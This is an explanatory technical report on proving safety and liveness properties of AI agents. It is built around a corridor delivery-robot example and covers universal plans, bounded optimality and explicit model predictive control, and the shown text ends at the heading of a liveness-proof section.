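# What can be proved about an AI agent before it acts: design-time, offline and online computation

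## What is worked out before an agent acts, and what do safety and liveness mean?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a thermostat, a warehouse robot, or a language model with access to somebody's email. People who build agents often want to know in advance how an agent will behave. For some agents and requirements, they can prove mathematically, before the agent first acts, that it will meet the requirement. Formal verification, the branch of computer science that supplies such proofs, divides requirements into two kinds. Safety properties require that something bad never happens ("the robot never hits anyone"), and liveness properties require that something good eventually happens ("the robot eventually delivers the parcel").

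How much can be proved about an agent depends on when its actions are computed. A designer can examine a finished table of actions line by line. If the agent computes its actions as it runs, the designer has to reason about the program and every situation that could arise.

### Design-time, offline and online computation

The usual division of an agent's computation comes from David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, which separates three kinds by who does the work and when. Design-time computation is the designer's work in building the agent. Offline computation is the agent's work before it has to act, such as learning from data or compiling background knowledge into a form it can use. Online computation is what the agent does between observing the world and acting in it.

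Poole and Mackworth give the example of a thermostat, which may be hard to design because it has to switch at exactly the right temperatures, but which computes almost nothing once installed. Similarly, a car-painting robot that always paints the same parts only senses that a part is in position and runs through its predefined motions. It would not detect that a part was different, so someone would have to redesign or reprogram it to handle a new one. At the other extreme is a flexible agent that could survive in arbitrary environments and accept new tasks while running. They think humans may be the only existing example, and even humans need time to adapt. Insects cope with complicated, changing surroundings but cannot take on arbitrary tasks.

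Most agents that people build mix these kinds of computation. *Agent Design Space*, a section of the book's third edition (2023), describes a purely offline agent as one that has found a solution for every state it could reach, so that acting may only require looking up an entry in a table. The delivery robot in the same section can plan its day offline but cannot plan for the people it will meet in the corridors. Goals divide in the same way. In the third edition's *Designing Agents*, the robot has standing goals, such as keeping the lab clean and not damaging itself, while the delivery orders arrive at run time.

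For a language model, training is offline computation and the reasoning it generates in answer to a request is online. Recent work has moved some of that reasoning offline. In *Sleep-time Compute*, Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025) gave models a context, such as the set-up of a mathematics problem, before the question arrived. The model drew inferences from the context and rewrote it, then later used the rewritten version to answer the question. On two adapted mathematics benchmarks, this took about a fifth of the usual online computation for the same accuracy, and it helped most when the question was easy to predict from the context. *Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (Lee, McLeish and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that periodically makes several passes over its recent context, stores the result in a set of quickly changing weights, and then clears its short-term memory.

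Both systems keep doing offline work between tasks after deployment. A design-time proof therefore has to cover whatever the agent later computes offline.

### What the designer knows and what the agent knows

Poole and Mackworth also distinguish the knowledge in the designer's mind from the knowledge in the agent's. With the thermostat, the designer has nearly all of it. A flexible agent has more of it, since it will know far more than the designer about its particular situation.

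In the 1980s, one school of robotics based a method on this gap. The prevailing view was that a machine knows a fact if its state contains a sentence expressing the fact, or sentences from which the fact follows. Rosenschein (1985), in *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics*, contrasted this with an account based on how the machine's states correspond to the world's. On this account, a machine in a given state carries the information that it is raining if it is raining in every situation in which the machine could be in that state, even if the state contains no sentence expressing that fact.

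*Rosenschein and Kaelbling* (1994), a page in an online survey of agent designs, describes the tools that followed. A programmer wrote down what an input bit meant ("whenever bit 1 is on, it is raining"), fixed facts (rain makes the ground wet) and rules for how things change (wet ground stays wet until the sun comes out). A compiler turned these into a circuit with an output bit that is on only if the ground is wet. All the reasoning took place at compile time. The circuit itself holds no sentences about rain, performs no inference, and responds within a provable time limit.

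An offline proof is usually something the designer knows about the agent, and the agent may be unable to represent it, let alone check it.

### A robot in a corridor

A small example makes the definitions clearer. It uses a simpler variant of the textbook's delivery robot. In *Agent Design Space*, one of that robot's sample goals is to bring Chris coffee and always have power. The example has the following rules.

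- The corridor has five cells in a row, numbered 0 to 4. The charger is in cell 0 and the delivery point is in cell 4.
- At each step the robot either waits, at no cost, or attempts to move to a neighbouring cell, at a cost of 1 unit of battery.
- The battery holds 10 units, and the charger refills it when the robot returns to cell 0.
- A passer-by can block an attempted move. The robot then stays where it is and still loses the unit. This happens at most twice per trip, where a trip begins with the first attempt to leave cell 0 and ends when the robot is back there.
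- Requests can arrive at any time. Each one asks for a parcel to go from cell 0 to cell 4, and the robot loads every waiting parcel before it sets out.

The safety requirement is that the battery is never empty away from the charger. The liveness requirement is that every request is eventually delivered.

Going out and back takes 8 moves, and two blocks raise the energy used to 10, which is all the battery holds. In the worst case, the robot reaches cell 0 with an empty battery, which the safety requirement allows.

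Choosing a 10-unit battery for a five-cell corridor is design-time work. The robot computes offline when it fills in a table with an action for every cell and battery level before its first trip. It computes online when it looks up the entry for cell 2 during a trip, or replans after somebody steps in front of it.

### Traces, policies and environment models

A trace is the record of one run, the sequence of states and actions from the start onwards. Writing each state as a pair of cell and battery level, and leaving out the parcels, one full trip reads:

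(0,10), (1,9), (1,8), (2,7), (3,6), (4,5), (3,4), (3,3), (2,2), (1,1), (0,0)

The passer-by blocked the robot once in cell 1 and once in cell 3. The theory works with infinite traces because many agents have no natural stopping point. If a run does stop, the usual convention is to repeat its last state for ever, and *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) follows it. The paper also defines a trace as a sequence of states alone, which loses no information because a state can include the action that led to it.

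A policy is a rule that gives an action for each history of observations. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, call this the agent function and distinguish it from the program that implements it. The function specifies what the agent does at each instant. If the program is still computing at that instant, the function's value is to do nothing, so the policy also reflects delays in the program. *Agents and Environments*, from the third edition of Poole and Mackworth's book, adds that no real agent has access to its whole history, so its program can use only current observations and whatever the agent has stored.

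A very simple program, called the shuttle here, is enough for the corridor. When the robot has parcels on board, it heads for cell 4. When it has none, it heads for cell 0, waits there until there is a request, then loads and leaves. The shuttle never reads the battery gauge. The designer knows from the arithmetic above that it doesn't need to, but the robot has no representation of this.

The environment model describes how the world responds. In Russell and Subramanian's version it consists of a set of states with a starting state, a function giving the next state for each state and action, and a filter that determines what the agent perceives. Their world is deterministic, so one policy in one environment produces exactly one history. The corridor is not like that, because an attempted move may succeed or fail. The model therefore gives a set of possible next states, as in the planning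 problems that Rodriguez, Bonet and colleagues (2021), in *Flexible FOND Planning with Explicit Fairness Assumptions*, study. (FOND stands for "fully observable non-deterministic": the agent sees the state it is in, but its actions can have several outcomes.)

A policy and an environment model together yield a set of traces, one for every pattern of requests and blocks that the model permits. A guarantee that the agent satisfies a requirement means that every trace in the set satisfies it, so a single trace that violates it, however unlikely, refutes the guarantee. Poole and Mackworth caution that such a proof is only as good as the model.

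### Safety and liveness, exactly

In 1977, Leslie Lamport informally described safety as bad things not happening and liveness as good things eventually happening. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985), a paper on concurrent programs, gives the definitions now in use. It defines a property as the set of runs that meet a requirement, where each run is an infinite sequence of states.

A property P is a safety property if every sequence outside P has a finite beginning, called a bad prefix, whose continuations are all outside P. In symbols, if σ is not in P, then for some i, the first i states of σ followed by any infinite sequence β form a sequence outside P. Suppose the corridor robot delivers its parcel without being blocked and then paces between cells 4 and 3. It reaches cell 4 with 6 units of battery left, and after six more moves it is back in cell 4 with none. Those ten steps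 are a bad prefix because the battery has been empty away from the charger, and nothing later can change that.

P is a liveness property if, for every finite sequence α, there is some infinite sequence β such that α followed by β is in P. "Every request is eventually delivered" is a liveness property because, however long a request has been waiting, it could still be delivered at the next step.

*Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* (Boker, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023) describes the same distinction in terms of whether an observer can falsify a property after watching a finite part of a run. An observer can see the robot violate its battery requirement, but can never be sure it has violated the delivery requirement, because at any given moment the robot may just be slow.

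In the definition of liveness, the continuation β ranges over all sequences of states, including ones that the world would never produce. Suppose a robot is stranded in cell 3 with a flat battery and a parcel on board. Under the corridor's rules, it will never deliver the parcel. But β can be a sequence in which the parcel appears in cell 4, so the stranded prefix still counts as extendable and "eventually delivered" is still a liveness property. The classification depends only on the requirement, so determining whether the robot can still deliver requires the environment model.

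Meeting one requirement is often trivial if the other does not matter. A robot can stay safe, for example, by never leaving its charger. *Qualitative Controller Synthesis for Consumption Markov Decision Processes* (Blahoudek, Brázdil and colleagues, 2020) shows the same tension in a more general setting, where the battery has a fixed capacity, each action uses energy, the agent can recharge in certain states, and outcomes depend on chance. In one example, the battery holds 20 units and the agent has two actions to choose from in the starting state. Always taking the cautious action is safe from 2 units upwards but never reaches the target. Always taking the bold action is unsafe at every starting level, even with a full battery. The agent can meet both requirements if it checks its battery level, which the shuttle did not need to do. Taking the bold action at 10 units or more and the cautious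 one otherwise is safe from 2 units upwards and has a positive chance of reaching the target.

### Every requirement splits in two

Many requirements are neither safety properties nor liveness properties. For example, "The robot keeps hold of the parcel until it reaches cell 4" forbids the robot from letting go early and also requires it to reach the cell. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

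To prove this, take any property P, and let S be the set of sequences whose every finite beginning can be extended to a sequence in P. S contains P. It is a safety property because any sequence outside S has a beginning that cannot be extended to a sequence in P, and every sequence with that beginning is also outside S. Now let L consist of P together with every sequence outside S. P is the intersection of S and L, because both contain P and any sequence in both must be in P. L is a liveness property because every finite sequence α has a continuation in L. If α has a continuation in P, that continuation is also in L. If it has none, all its continuations are outside S and therefore in L.

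For the robot with the parcel, S is the property that the robot does not let go of the parcel before it reaches cell 4. L is the slightly odd property that the robot either reaches cell 4 or lets go on the way. When S holds, L is equivalent to the robot reaching cell 4.

Splitting a property into safety and liveness is useful because the two parts need different proofs. Proving safety requires an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and remains true after every step, while proving liveness requires a ranking function, a number that falls with each step and cannot fall for ever. Alpern and Schneider show in the same paper that, given at least two states, every property is also the intersection of two liveness properties, but that decomposition has little use.

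The theorem covers only requirements that each trace meets or violates on its own. Other requirements, such as not leaking a secret, concern sets of traces, because whether one trace is acceptable depends on the others. These are neither safety nor liveness properties as defined above, but Clarkson and Schneider extend both notions to sets of traces and prove a matching theorem.

### Deadlines

A small change in wording can move a requirement between liveness and safety. "The parcel is eventually delivered" is a liveness requirement, but "the parcel is delivered within 6 steps of the robot setting out" is a safety requirement, because once six steps pass without a delivery, the trace has failed, and a delivery at step 7 does not change that. Six is the right limit for this corridor because it allows for four moves and two blocks.

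A customer would normally prefer the deadline, because "eventually" sets no limit on the wait. The deadline is also the stronger statement, since a robot that sets out for every request and always delivers within 6 steps will eventually deliver. So people can get part of what they want from liveness by proving a safety property, provided that they know a bound and the model supports it.

*Sooner Is Safer Than Later* (Henzinger, 1992) considers deadlines measured in seconds. A count of steps always increases as a run continues, but a mathematical model may let a run go on forever while its clock gets closer and closer to the sixth second without reaching it. In such a run the parcel never arrives, yet the deadline never passes. Henzinger therefore defines safety and liveness relative to a condition, such as that time progresses. When that condition excludes these runs, the deadline behaves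 like a safety property again.

### Other uses of the words

The meanings of these terms vary between textbooks and research papers. Poole and Mackworth use safety to mean avoiding situations that may be bad for the agent, liveness for whether the agent gets stuck somewhere, and fairness for whether it eventually gets around to each of the things it should do. Under the formal definition, that kind of fairness is a liveness property, close to what Alpern and Schneider list as guaranteed service.

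Getting stuck can violate either liveness or safety. A robot that stops in cell 2 with a charged battery and waits there forever violates a liveness property. But Alpern and Schneider classify freedom from deadlock as a safety property, because a deadlock, in which several processes each wait for another, happens at an identifiable moment and cannot be undone. The formal notion of liveness therefore covers both of the textbook's terms as long as "stuck" means failing to make progress, not reaching a dead end.

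Papers on language-model agents do not yet agree on how to use "safety" and "liveness". *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (2025) sorts thirty properties into liveness, safety, completeness and fairness. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, calls any formula of temporal logic, the standard formal language for statements about what happens over time, a "safety property". That would make "eventually delivered" a safety property too. This report uses both terms as Alpern and Schneider defined them.

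### Fairness as an assumption about the world

In verification, "fairness" usually refers instead to an assumption that the world, or the machine's own scheduler, does not block certain events forever. Liveness proofs often need this assumption. If a passer-by could block the robot at every attempt, no policy could guarantee a delivery.

van Glabbeek and Höfner (2018), in *Progress, Justness and Fairness*, describe such an assumption as a way of striking certain infinite runs off the list. What remains is a conditional guarantee. The good event happens as long as the system behaves fairly, and otherwise, in their words, "all bets are off". They point to an even more basic assumption, progress, which says that a system able to take a step will eventually take one. Without it no interesting liveness property holds, since any run might just halt, and authors tend to rely on it without mentioning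 it.

Under weak fairness, an action that stays possible without interruption from some point on eventually happens. Strong fairness guarantees this even if the action only becomes possible again and again. For example, a passer-by might step aside after each of the robot's failed attempts and step back just as it tries again. The way is clear infinitely often but never stays clear, so weak fairness allows the robot to be blocked forever, while strong fairness rules this out.

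Rodriguez and colleagues describe a related distinction in planning, between two established kinds of solution for an agent whose actions have uncertain outcomes. A strong solution reaches the goal within a bounded number of steps even if an adversary picks every outcome. A strong-cyclic solution may loop, but it eventually reaches the goal on the assumption that no possible outcome is skipped for ever. In the corridor, an adversary who could block the robot any number of times would defeat every policy. If the passer-by instead satisfied the strong-cyclic assumption, a robot with an inexhaustible battery would eventually get the parcel through.

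The robot's battery holds only 10 units, so assuming fairness is not enough to keep it from going flat. If the robot enters cell 1 with 9 units left and the passer-by blocks it nine times in a row, the battery runs out. This run satisfies the fairness assumption, which excludes only infinite runs and so cannot rule out a failure after finitely many steps. The corridor therefore has a stricter rule of at most two blocks per trip. This rule is a safety property, because a third block violates it immediately, and it limits how much battery a trip can use.

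## Why not work out every decision in advance?

Proofs would be much simpler if every agent could look up its actions in a finished table, as the corridor robot can. But tables grow quickly with the number of things an agent must consider, and AI researchers have argued since the 1980s about how far this growth rules out using them.

### A reaction for every situation

A classical planning program takes a starting state and a goal and returns a sequence of actions, which is of little use once something unexpected happens. Schoppers (1987), in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, proposed a "universal plan" that fixes only the goal and stores a reaction for every situation the robot might meet. A program can generate this plan automatically. Which parts the robot carries out depends on how the world behaves, so one universal plan can replace every classical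 plan for that goal.

For the corridor robot, a situation consists of its position (5 values), its battery level (11 values, from 0 to 10), the number of times the passer-by may still block it on this trip (3 values) and whether it has delivered its parcels (2 values). That makes 5 × 11 × 3 × 2 = 330 situations, so the table would fit on a few sheets of paper.

If the corridor has twenty doors, each open or shut independently of the others, the doors have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, and the table needs 346,030,080 entries. Each additional door doubles the number of entries, so forty doors need about 363 trillion.

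### Ginsberg's counting argument

A large table may have a short description, so these numbers alone do not rule out working out every decision in advance. In *Universal Planning* (1989), Ginsberg defined a universal plan as any function from situations to actions that the agent can carry out immediately. He asked how many logic gates a circuit needs to compute such a plan, and argued that most universal plans have no short description.

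Suppose an agent has *n* on/off sensors and *a* on/off actuators, and every combination of sensor readings is possible. A universal plan sets every actuator in each of the 2ⁿ situations, so there are 2^(a·2ⁿ) such plans. A gate with two inputs can be one of 16 types, and each gate input and actuator can be connected to any gate or sensor, so *g* gates can form at most 16^g × (g + n)^(2g + a) circuits. When there are fewer circuits than plans, some plans have no circuit of that size. Ginsberg concluded that the number of gates needed for some plans grows on the order of 2ⁿ.

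Suppose the agent senses only the twenty doors and decides only whether to go or wait. The doors can give 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations of readings, so there are 2^1,048,576 possible plans. There are fewer than 2^1,013,000 circuits of 30,000 gates, so they can implement fewer than one plan in 2^35,000. A typical plan needs about 31,000 gates, which is well below 2²⁰ but nearly doubles with each extra door.

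Ginsberg's best-known example is a robot that has to stack nine labelled blocks to spell "fruitcake". The blocks can be arranged in more than 9! = 362,880 ways. He concluded that an agent in an uncertain world should look, then think, and only then leap. He did not object to planning in advance for every reasonably likely contingency, or even the vaguely likely ones, and he accepted approximate tables for tasks such as locomotion. But an agent with an incomplete table must either replan when something unlikely happens or accept the table's limits.

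### Caches and structure

Schoppers's reply, *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (1989), describes universal plans as stores of ready-made reactions to classes of situations. They reduce the average time the agent takes to choose a response but use more memory. Schoppers thought both extremes of this trade-off undesirable, but defended using more memory. Ginsberg's rejoinder, *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (1989), distinguishes plans that cover all situations from caches that cover only some and mainly store the results of earlier planning.

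Another objection is that the counting argument is about arbitrary functions, and few useful tasks are arbitrary. Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, pointed out that the same argument would prove vision impossible, since an arbitrary function of an image needs a circuit exponential in the number of pixels. In one day he wrote Blockhead, a program that solves a more general version of the fruitcake problem, copying any stack of blocks. Its central circuit has 152 gates, and Chapman showed it working with 45 blocks, which have about 10⁵⁶ arrangements.

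Blockhead is weaker evidence than it appears from those numbers. Some of the difficulty has moved into perception, because the circuit relies on a visual system that can find a block with a given label and keep markers on several blocks at once. The markers are also a form of memory, so Blockhead is not what Ginsberg calls a universal plan, which depends only on the current sensor readings. Ginsberg had already complained that an earlier solution to the fruitcake problem used sensors designed for the purpose, such as one that reported how much of the word was finished.

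Schoppers answered the counting argument in *Estimating Reaction Plan Size* (1994). Ginsberg had assumed that the sensors vary independently, but in most worlds many combinations of sensor readings never occur. If w combinations can occur, the average plan grows as w/log w. Schoppers's own plans were far smaller than average. A world of N blocks has roughly N^N states, but his plans for it grew only as N³, because they used variables that could stand for any block. For nine blocks, N^N is about 387 million and N³ is 729, though plan size also depends on a constant factor.

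The shuttle program relies on the same kind of regularity. Its few lines cover all 330 situations, and they also cover all 346 million if the doors don't affect where the robot should go. As Bäckström, Jonsson and Jonsson write in *Macros, Reactive Plans and Compact Representations* (2012), "compactness means structure". Ginsberg was right about arbitrary plans, but many real tasks have structure, as his critics said. It remained unclear whether every planning problem has enough structure for a compact plan.

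### A limit on small, fast plans

Jonsson and Bäckström, in *On the Size of Reactive Plans* (1996), proved that some planning problems almost certainly have no plan that covers every situation and is both compact and fast to run. Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström revised the theorem in *Towards Efficient Universal Planning* (2000).

In their setting, a state lists which of a finite set of facts are true, and each action has preconditions and effects. A universal plan takes a state and returns an action, unless it reports success or that it cannot handle the state. It must never return an action that the agent cannot carry out. The theorem also uses a weak condition called acceptance-completeness, which requires that an agent following the plan from any state where the goal is reachable will reach it after finitely many steps. The route need not be short, and if the goal is out of reach, the plan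 may keep returning actions forever. In the previous section's terms, this is a liveness guarantee for a world in which actions always work.

The theorem concerns universal plans whose size and time to choose an action both grow at most polynomially with the size of the problem description. Such plans cannot be acceptance-complete for all planning problems unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

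The proof turns logical formulas into planning problems. Each formula has n true-or-false variables and is made up of clauses, such as "a or b or not c", that must all hold. For each n, Jonsson and Bäckström define a single set of actions. Some actions set a variable to true or false, and others mark a clause that the chosen values satisfy. The goal is to mark every possible clause, and the clauses that are not in the formula are already marked at the start. The agent can reach the goal exactly when some choice of values satisfies the formula, and it never needs more than 8n³ + 2n steps. A small, fast, acceptance-complete plan for these actions would therefore make it possible to determine quickly whether any formula with n variables can be satisfied, by following the plan and seeing whether it reports success.

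Deciding such formulas is as hard as any problem in NP, the class of questions of the form "is there an x that passes this quick test?" NP belongs to the first level of the polynomial hierarchy. The second level includes questions of the form "is there an x such that, for every y, the pair passes?", and each further level adds another alternation between "there is" and "for every". Most complexity theorists believe that the levels keep getting harder. If the hierarchy collapsed to its second level, even a question from the tenth level could be restated as one from the second. Karp and Lipton proved in 1982 that this would happen if a polynomial amount of stored help for each problem size were enough to solve every problem in NP quickly.

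The stored help can be anything, even something no program could compute. So if the hierarchy does not collapse, the missing plans do not exist, and no amount of design-time work would produce them. The theorem holds even when every action has at most two preconditions and never makes a true fact false. A later section covers how hard it is to find an agent that does exist.

Dropping either limit makes the task easy. With unlimited space, the designer can build a purely offline agent by storing the first action of a shortest plan for every state in a decision tree, which is fast to search but exponentially large. With unlimited time, a purely online agent can carry a planner of fixed size and compute a shortest plan at every step. The theorem rules out a general-purpose agent that is as fast as the offline agent and as small as the online one. Such an agent can still exist for particular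 classes of problem. For example, if a planner can find shortest plans in polynomial time, running it at each step gives a small, fast universal plan.

Jonsson and colleagues also found a partial way around the problem using randomness. If the agent can undo every action with one further action, it can choose actions at random until it reaches the goal, and each decision is quick. If it still hasn't reached the goal after enough steps, it can stop and report with any chosen level of confidence that the goal is unreachable. But reaching the goal may take exponentially many steps, and the corridor robot could not use this method because no single action restores a spent unit of battery.

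### The best program for a given machine

Thinking before leaping also has a cost, because the world does not wait. Russell and Subramanian made this cost part of their definition of a good agent. A perfectly rational agent would choose the best action at every instant, which no real machine can do in a non-trivial environment, since working out the best action takes time. They therefore fix the machine and the environment and have the designer choose among programs instead of actions. For a machine M and a set of environments E, an agent is bounded-optimal if its program is

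l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that M can run,

where V is the expected value of what happens when M runs l in E. A program that deliberates too long scores badly because it acts too late. At least one program always attains the maximum, since a machine with limited memory can hold only finitely many. For a chess computer with 8 megabytes of memory, or 2²⁶ bits, the number is 2^(2²⁶). Russell and Subramanian did not try to find the best of those, and turned to a problem that they could solve.

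A mail-sorting machine reads the address on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. The next letter arrives at an unpredictable time, and the machine has to finish before then. The designer has several recognition procedures, each with a run time and a quality, meaning the expected reward from acting on its answer. A program runs some of these procedures in a fixed order. When the next letter arrives, the machine acts on the answer from the highest-quality procedure that has finished.

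Suppose the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 10 seconds. The three procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the machine runs them in that order, they would finish after 2, 7 and 14 seconds, so the letter always arrives before the third is done. The letter arrives between 2 and 7 seconds with probability 0.5, and between 7 and 10 seconds with probability 0.3. The program is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. Running only the third procedure, which gives the best answers, is worth 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

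Russell and Subramanian then simulated a sorter that could choose from 40 neural networks, with run times t from 1 to 40 and accuracy 1 − e^(−0.9t). The best sequence of networks and the best single network both peaked at around 6 letters a minute, where the sequence did about 7% better on the same hardware. A quick first network gives the machine an answer to fall back on, so it rejects fewer letters. The sequence's advantage grew as arrival times became more variable.

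The optimality proof is about an average, so it does not guarantee that any particular letter reaches the right bin. The one guarantee that holds on every run is that the sorter never jams. A jam happens when a letter is still waiting for a decision as the next one arrives, and this machine always acts on the waiting letter at that moment. The guarantee comes from the architecture, so it holds whichever networks the designer loads.

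### Controllers that look up and controllers that solve

Control engineers face the same choice between storing decisions in advance and computing them as the system runs. In model predictive control (MPC), a controller uses a model of the system to find the best sequence of actions over a fixed number of future steps, called the horizon. It applies the first action, observes the result and solves the problem again. Mackworth and Zhang, in *A Formal Approach to Agent Design* (2003), wrote that such methods were generally either limited to linear systems or too computationally demanding for real-time embedded use.

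Bemporad (2000), in *Explicit solution of model predictive control via multiparametric quadratic programming*, showed how to do all the optimisation offline for linear systems with constraints. The result, explicit MPC, gives the same actions as solving the problem at each step. Schaller, Arnström and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Generation of Explicit Quadratic Programming Solvers*, explain why this is possible. At the best solution, some constraints are at their limit, as when a thruster is at full power. As long as the same constraints stay at their limits, the solution x depends on the measured state θ in a simple way:

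x = F_k θ + g_k, whenever H_k θ ≤ j_k.

Each k stands for one combination of constraints at their limits, and the inequality describes the flat-sided region of states where that combination applies. The offline solve computes the four sets of coefficients for every region, so the online controller only has to find the region that contains θ and evaluate its formula. In four applications, Schaller and colleagues' generated code ran up to a thousand times faster than a standard solver, and some solutions took only hundreds of nanoseconds.

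With m constraints there are 2^m combinations to consider. Many of them correspond to no state, but the number of remaining regions can still grow exponentially. *Explicit MPC for the constrained zonotope case with low-rank matrix updates* (Mihai, Stoican and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of listing these regions as exponential in both the dimension of the system and the horizon.

As in the blocks world, the actual size can be much smaller than the worst case. In *Certifiable Explicit Model Predictive Control for Spacecraft Rendezvous under Bounded Disturbances*, Silva and Silvestre (2026) built a table for steering a spacecraft towards another in orbit. At a horizon of 16 steps, the table took up 1.85 megabytes. At 51 steps it took up 10.5 megabytes, small enough for the flight computer of a miniature satellite, and each lookup took less than 300 nanoseconds. They kept the table small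 partly by limiting how many inputs the optimisation could choose freely.

### Training and reasoning at run time

Developers of language models make a similar choice between doing computation once, in training, and doing it again for every request. Recent measurements show that the better choice depends heavily on the task.

Extra computation at run time can make up for a smaller model. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) compared the accuracy of open models with the computation they used, and found some small models that no other model beat with the same amount of computation. They achieved this by reasoning at much greater length. *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) tested a model with 2.6 billion parameters that goes through four rounds of internal processing before it produces each token (a word or piece of a word).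 It scored 26.7% on the 2026 AIME, a 30-problem mathematics competition, against 3.33% for a conventional model with 4 billion parameters, or eight problems against one. The smaller model used 2.63 times as much computation per token, but the two models were also trained differently, so the extra computation may not explain the whole gap.

Run-time reasoning can waste money in translation. *The Price of Reasoning* (2026) tested translation models on about 18,100 sentence pairs. Reasoning before each translation raised the running cost sharply and lowered the quality score by slightly more than one percentage point. Reasoning during training helped only marginally. The running cost matters most for a widely used model, because it soon exceeds the cost of training.

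Developers can also use training to make run-time search more productive. In *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026), a small model learns to suggest approaches to a problem, and a second model tries them. To score eight sets of suggestions for one problem, the training procedure generates 1,024 trial answers, and a judge model assesses each one. After training, generating suggestions adds only one short model call per problem.

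*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) analyzes a simplified mathematical model in which a system draws several answers and a reward model selects one. In this setting, extra computation at run time helps more than extra training if the reward model is good and the task is easy enough, and the advantage shrinks as tasks get harder. The looped model's result on competition problems does not contradict this, because that model refines a single answer rather than selecting from several. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, also notes that the gains from run-time computation depend on the task and on the method of search or verification.

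### What each choice leaves to prove

A designer can check the corridor robot's table entry by entry. For each of the 330 situations, the designer looks up the stored action, lists what could happen next (the move succeeds or the passer-by blocks it) and confirms that no outcome breaks the battery requirement or leads to a situation where following the table would later break it. A computer that checks a million entries a second would finish the twenty-door table in under six minutes, but would need more than eleven years for the forty-door table.

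To prove liveness, the designer has to check each entry and also show that the robot makes progress when it follows the entries in sequence. "Move right in cell 2" and "move left in cell 3" may each look harmless, but together they keep the robot moving back and forth between the two cells forever.

Silva and Silvestre's table has a finite number of regions, but the spacecraft can be in infinitely many states. They therefore compute the exact set of states it can reach from every permitted starting point under every permitted disturbance, and check that the whole set stays within the limits. Simulating many random flights would not guarantee that the limits always hold, because a flight that nobody simulated could violate them. The table must also cover every state the spacecraft can reach, because it gives no action for states outside its regions.

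Even to bound an online planner's running time, a proof must cover every input the planner may meet. For a lookup, Schaller and colleagues can state the maximum number of arithmetic operations in advance. Common online solvers take exponential time in the worst case. *Exact Worst-Case Execution-Time Analysis for Implicit Model Predictive Control* (2023) notes that they are usually far faster in practice, but that measurements cannot cover all possible inputs. In *A Unifying Complexity Certification Framework for Active-Set Methods for Convex Quadratic Programming* (2020), Arnström and Axehill obtained a guarantee by working out offline which steps the solver would take for every parameter value of interest. A later section describes other proofs about online decisions.

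An agent can also fail to reach its goal even when every plan its planner returns is correct. Jonsson and Bäckström give an example that amounts to a robot with a parcel to deliver and a light switch it can flip. Its planner returns "switch the light off, then deliver" when the light is on, and "switch the light on, then deliver" when the light is off. Both plans would work, but a robot that carries out only the first action and then replans will flip the switch forever. Requiring the shortest plan solves the problem, because each action then reduces the number of steps left by one.

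Training a language model produces weights, not a list of decisions. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible prompts of just ten tokens, so nobody can check the model's responses one at a time. Moving work from run time into training may make a model cheaper to run, but the designer still can't check every decision in advance.

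## How is a guarantee proved before the agent runs?

A designer can cover all of an agent's decisions with one argument that proves something about single steps and uses it to draw a conclusion about whole runs. The designer then doesn't need to check each decision separately, or go through traces one at a time, which would be impossible because they have no end. The two standard forms of this argument, named in the first section, are an invariant for safety and a ranking function for liveness. *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1987) explains why each kind of property needs its own form of proof.

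Any violation of a safety property happens at a particular step. If the invariant holds at the start, every step preserves it, and no violation can happen while it holds, then no step can cause a first violation.

A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, so no single step can violate it. It is violated only if the good thing never happens. A ranking function proves that this is impossible by assigning each state a whole number that can't drop below zero and that falls with every step until the good thing happens. Since the number can't fall forever, the wait must end.

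### The robot never goes flat

For the corridor robot, let p be its distance from the charger, b its battery level and j the number of times the passer-by may still block it on this trip. At the start, p = 0, b = 10 and j = 2. The invariant is

b ≥ p + j.

The condition means that the robot always has enough charge to get home, even if the passer-by uses every remaining block on the way. Away from the charger, p is at least 1, so b is also at least 1 and the battery is not empty. The proof still has to show that every kind of step preserves the condition.

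| Step | What changes | Does b ≥ p + j still hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | Nothing | Yes |
| Blocked attempt | b and j fall by 1 | Yes |
| Move towards the charger | b and p fall by 1 | Yes |
| Recharge in cell 0 | b becomes 10, j becomes 2 | Yes, since 10 ≥ 0 + 2 |
| Move away from the charger | b falls by 1, p rises by 1 | Only if b ≥ p + j + 2 beforehand |

Only the outward moves still need checking. On the way out, the robot has used one unit for each cell it has crossed and one for each block, so b = 10 − p − (2 − j) = 8 − p + j. An outward move is therefore harmless if 8 − p + j ≥ p + j + 2, or p ≤ 3. The shuttle program makes outward moves only from cells 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the condition always holds. The robot has 6 units to spare in cell 0, 4 in cell 1, 2 in cell 2 and none in cell 3. Blocks don't change these margins because each one lowers both b and j by 1.

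This check relied on a fact that b ≥ p + j does not imply. A loaded robot in cell 3 with 4 units left and one block still possible satisfies the condition, since 4 ≥ 3 + 1. But the shuttle would take it to cell 4 with 3 units left, where it needs 5. The robot never reaches that state, but the proof has to show this too. The designer therefore strengthens the invariant to b = 8 − p + j on the way out and b = p + j on the way home. The two formulas agree in cell 4, where the robot turns round, and every step preserves them. Finding a condition strong enough that every step preserves it is often the hardest part of a safety proof.

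### Every parcel arrives

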